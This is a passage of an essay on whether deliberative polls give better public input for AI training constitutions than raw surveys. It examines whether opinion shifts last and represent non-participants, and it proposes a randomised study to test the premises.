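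In deliberative polls, groups did not generally move towards the views of men, the better educated or the better off. Advantaged members moved slightly further towards the others' views than the others moved towards theirs. Surveys of more than 3,000 American jurors also found that gender and other demographic differences were poor predictors of satisfaction with jury service. That is weaker evidence, because people who are used to being ignored may be satisfied with very little.

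Sanders's objection still applies to who attends and which arguments organisers put in the briefing. Meta's 2023 forum had about four Spanish participants with no more than primary schooling, too few to show whether discussion treated such people fairly. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may also find it hard to say so to nine strangers on camera, and a line in the briefing about "reducing loneliness" is a poor substitute for that person's account. Sanders proposes giving testimony a larger role, so that people can describe their experience without arguing for a shared position. Organisers could collect written accounts from heavy users beforehand and give the accounts to every group.

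Fishkin's jury analogy is also weaker for questions of value, such as whether adults should be free to pursue romance with a chatbot, because a trial mainly establishes what happened. The Japanese case involved a factual matter too, since people had overlooked a consequence of the proposal.

There is another reason to prefer deliberated input, which doesn't require anyone to become wiser. Sometimes the raw answers contain no stable majority to follow. Suppose a company is choosing between three memory settings, and a third of the public holds each of these rankings:

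| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Off | On | Ask every time |
| Group B | On | Ask every time | Off |
| Group C | Ask every time | Off | On |

Two thirds prefer "off" to "on", two thirds prefer "on" to "ask every time", and two thirds prefer "ask every time" to "off", so whichever setting the company picks, a majority would prefer another one.

Such cycles cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked, meaning the options can be placed in a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Here the natural line runs from "off" through "ask every time" to "on". Group A does not fit this line, since its members rank the middle option last, perhaps because they hate being interrupted.

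Farrar and colleagues measured how close a sample comes to this condition:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of people in the sample and m is the size of the largest group whose rankings all fit a single line. On revenue-sharing, S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the weekend. In the first session, it rose by 0.21 among people discussing the issue and by 0.07 among the rest. On the airport, it rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. Deliberation can therefore make it easier to identify what a majority wants, at least on an issue that people have not thought about much.

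People may agree on a rule because they adopted the experts' or organisers' way of describing the choice. If a briefing presents an AI model's memory as a trade-off between privacy and convenience, participants may learn to rank memory settings by those two criteria and stop mentioning other concerns, such as interruptions. Their preferences may then be more orderly and easier to act on, but not necessarily closer to what they care about.

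Organisers could test more directly whether a changed opinion should carry more weight than the original by asking the participants. Marta, the invented participant who first rated a proposal on chatbot romance at 8 and later at 4, could see both answers side by side and say which one a company should follow. People might favour their later answer just to appear consistent, so organisers should ask some time after the event, without saying which answer came first.

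### Do the changes last?

If people change their minds because they have understood something, the change should last. America in One Room is the best test of this so far. Participants deliberated on five policy areas over a weekend in a Dallas hotel. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed them and a control group of 844 people before and after the event, and again ten months later. They combined answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

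| Area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |

The last column is calculated from the published changes. Most of the big shifts had largely disappeared. Health was the exception, but a pandemic had started in the meantime and could have affected anyone's views on health policy. When Fishkin and colleagues subtracted the control group's changes over the whole period, the lasting effects on policy opinions appeared to "wash out".

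Other effects lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 presidential campaign more closely than the control group, and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The control group had started with about 5 points more Republicans and 3 points fewer Democrats, which could account for roughly a third of the gap between the two leads.

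Fishkin and colleagues argue that opinions that fade after participants return to their usual friends and news sources do not undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. Similarly, a judge forgetting the details of a case a year later does not show that the verdict was wrong.

That is a fair defence if people went back to their old views because they forgot the reasons for changing them. It is much weaker if they changed their minds in Dallas because of the friendly atmosphere, or if they later heard better arguments on the other side. The average scores do not show which explanation is right. A follow-up survey could test for forgetting by reminding a random half of the participants of the main arguments from both sides before they answer. If those participants return to the views they held after deliberating, forgetting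 is the likely explanation.

The fading is also a practical problem for a company. A rule based on a forum may take months to reach a product, and by then even the people who recommended it may have returned to their earlier view. Users will need to see the reasons for the rule when they encounter it, for example in a short explanation next to the memory setting.

### Does it stand for people who did not deliberate?

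Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, supports deliberation but opposes giving small deliberating groups the power to decide for everyone else. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she considers two attractions of such groups: random selection makes them representative of the public, and deliberation filters out uninformed opinions. She argues that the filtering makes the group less representative. Participants arrive with roughly the same opinions as the public. If deliberation doesn't change those opinions, there was little point in convening the group, and if it does, the group no longer reflects what the public thinks.

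People who have read the same briefing and heard the same experts still disagree, which undercuts defenders' reply that the group now shows what everyone else would think after deliberating. After Meta's 2023 forum, 54 per cent of Spanish participants favoured humanlike chatbots and the rest did not, so a Spaniard who did not take part cannot tell from the result which side they would have joined.

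Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference "politically blind" when people accept a decision with no reason to expect that it matches what they would decide after reflection. Her example is a voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin. People can know little about a subject without deferring blindly in this sense. Marta's neighbour Luis may know nothing about screen readers and still sensibly trust a disability organisation whose aims he shares to say how a chatbot should work with screen readers. He has no comparable reason to trust whichever side wins a vote at a forum.

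Fishkin answers that the deference need not be blind, because a well-run event shows why people changed their minds. In Japan, anyone could understand the worry about investment risk and decide whether they shared it. He adds that society has to make some collective decision, and if the majority is to decide, he would rather follow one that has thought about the issue than one that has mostly seen headlines.

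This reply is convincing for a national pension system, which has to be the same for everyone, but less so for much of what chatbots do. A company can let Luis switch memory on while Marta leaves it off, so neither has to defer to the other. It could use deliberated input to choose the default and to write the explanation users see before they change it. But the company does need a single rule on whether a chatbot may help someone deceive a third person, and Fishkin's argument applies there.

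Fishkin would eventually like to remove the problem by letting everyone deliberate. In 2004 he and Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to discuss the issues in groups. Stanford's automated moderator, which ran Meta's discussions, could make this cheaper. But most people are unlikely to spend a day discussing a chatbot's rules, so companies will have to rely on samples.

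Stanford could still give outsiders more reason to trust the result by publishing where participants from each starting position ended up and the reasons they gave. If Luis learned that most participants who, like him, had rated romantic chatbots at 8 still supported them afterwards, he would know that the overall majority probably doesn't speak for him. If most of them had changed their minds because of something he had never considered, he would have some reason to expect that he would too. Accepting the result would then no longer be blind by Lafont's definition.

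She also sees a use for deliberating groups that have no power to decide. If a minority view wins over most of a representative sample, its supporters can use the result to reopen the public debate. A company could similarly publish its forum's recommendation and reasons, and invite public comment before it adopts a rule.

All of this assumes that the group mirrored the public at the start. According to OpenAI, some of its grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. Most teams also struggled to reach people with poor access to digital technology.

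If a sample's attitudes to AI differ from the public's, this can distort the apparent effect of deliberation as well as the starting figures. Suppose AI optimists make up 60 per cent of a sample but only 40 per cent of the public. Deliberation lowers their support for a proposal from 80 to 70 per cent, and everyone else's from 50 to 20 per cent. Support in the sample falls by 18 points, from 68 to 50 per cent. If the whole public had deliberated, it would have fallen by 22 points, from 62 to 40 per cent.

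If participants' attitudes to AI differ from the public's, weighting their answers by attitude would correct the imbalance, provided that a high-quality survey shows how common each attitude is. Weighting would not help if the sceptics who attend a weekend on AI are more open to persuasion than those who stay away. To find out, an organiser could randomly select some of the people who declined to take part, offer them a much larger fee, and check whether their opinions change in the same way as those of the other participants.

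### Does the gain survive training?

A constitution usually shows only which side won, so many changes of opinion would not alter it. In Taiwan's deliberative poll, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent. A company that adopted every proposal with majority support would write the same rule before and after deliberation, while one that required 70 per cent would drop it.

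In the first survey at Meta's 2023 forum, more Americans supported than opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, but in the second, more opposed it. A constitution based on the first survey might therefore allow the practice, while one based on the second would rule it out. Both surveys would lead to the same principle on limiting chatbots to friendly companionship.

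Some results cannot become training principles. The forum's best-supported finding was that deliberation made people more favourable to memory that they know about and can delete. Training can teach a model to mention that it remembers something, but engineers have to build the delete button. When CIP moderated the statements for Anthropic's constitution, it removed requests about product features, and the same procedure might have removed the part of this finding about deletion.

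Conditions and reasons can also be lost when rules are worded. "Tell users when you draw on an earlier conversation, because they may be sharing the device" gives a model some guidance on what to do if a different person seems to be typing, but "Be transparent about memory" does not. If deliberation mainly teaches people to attach conditions to their support, a short list of general principles will leave out most of what they learned.

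Anthropic's comparison of two models showed that different constitutions can produce measurably different behaviour. But neither constitution came from people who had deliberated, and no company is known to have trained one model on raw input and another on deliberated input from the same population.

### A study that would test all four premises

Such a study would start with a large sample of the public. A first survey would ask people to rate concrete rules, rank rival ones, answer factual questions, and describe their use of chatbots and their attitude to AI. Everyone willing to take part in any version of the event would then enter a lottery for one of three groups:

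| Group | Briefing and expert answers | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only (the control group) | No | No |
| Briefing only | Yes | No |
| Briefing and discussion | Yes | Yes |

The briefing-only group would go through the briefing material in a supervised session, since people may not read material sent by post. Both groups that receive a briefing would watch the same recorded expert session, so that the discussion is the main difference between them. While one group talks, the other would write down arguments for and against each rule, so that both spend about the same amount of time thinking. All three groups would have the same access to a chatbot, so that trying a chatbot can't explain differences between the groups.

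Two teams with different views on AI would each write a balanced briefing, and the organisers would assign the two versions at random. If people's opinions depend heavily on which version they read, the framing accounts for much of the result.

The discussion group has to be larger than the others, because people who talk to each other influence each other's answers. With groups of size m and a correlation of ρ between the answers of people in the same group, the required number of participants grows by a factor of

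1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If people deliberate in groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the discussion arm needs 1.45 times as many people as it would if their answers were independent. If detecting an effect of half a point on a 0–10 scale takes about 565 people per arm, as estimated for Meta's forum, the discussion arm would need about 820.

Everyone would answer the main questions again at the end of the event and six months later. In the later survey, a random half of each group would first see a reminder of the main arguments, and everyone would choose which of their own earlier answers a company should follow.

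Drafters would then write one constitution from the control group's answers and another from the discussion group's, without knowing which was which. They would also write two constitutions from random halves of the control group. Any difference between those two would come from chance and drafting, so the control and discussion groups' constitutions would need to differ clearly more to show an effect of discussion. The company would train several models on each constitution, because a single training run might be unusual.

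New participants from the public would compare the models' responses without knowing which constitution each model had been given. Half would read the briefing first. The prompts should include ordinary requests and cases where the constitutions call for different behaviour. A separate team would check whether each model follows its constitution, since participants may like a response that breaks a rule the public asked for.

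| Premise | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reasons and information caused the change | Opinion depends on which team wrote the briefing, or groups mostly move towards their initial majority |
| The changed opinion has a better claim | Six months later, most people who changed their minds choose their original answer, even after a reminder of the arguments |
| It stands for people who did not deliberate | People who first declined and came for a larger fee change their opinions in a different direction |
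| The gain survives training | Judges see no more difference between the raw and deliberated models than between the twins |

If only judges who had read the briefing prefer the deliberated model, the company would learn that the rule needs explaining. If people who have read nothing also prefer it, that would partly answer Lafont, because people who took no part in the reasoning would be endorsing its result. A small preference would be hard to detect. Choices between Anthropic's two models split about 53 to 47, and finding a difference of that size reliably takes roughly 2,200 independent judgments.

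The study would be expensive, but a company could run it in stages and compare the constitutions before training anything. If the raw and deliberated versions differ no more than the twins do, the company should check whether the survey answers changed. If they did, the drafting failed to capture the change and should be redone. An ordinary survey would have been enough for any questions where the answers stayed the same.
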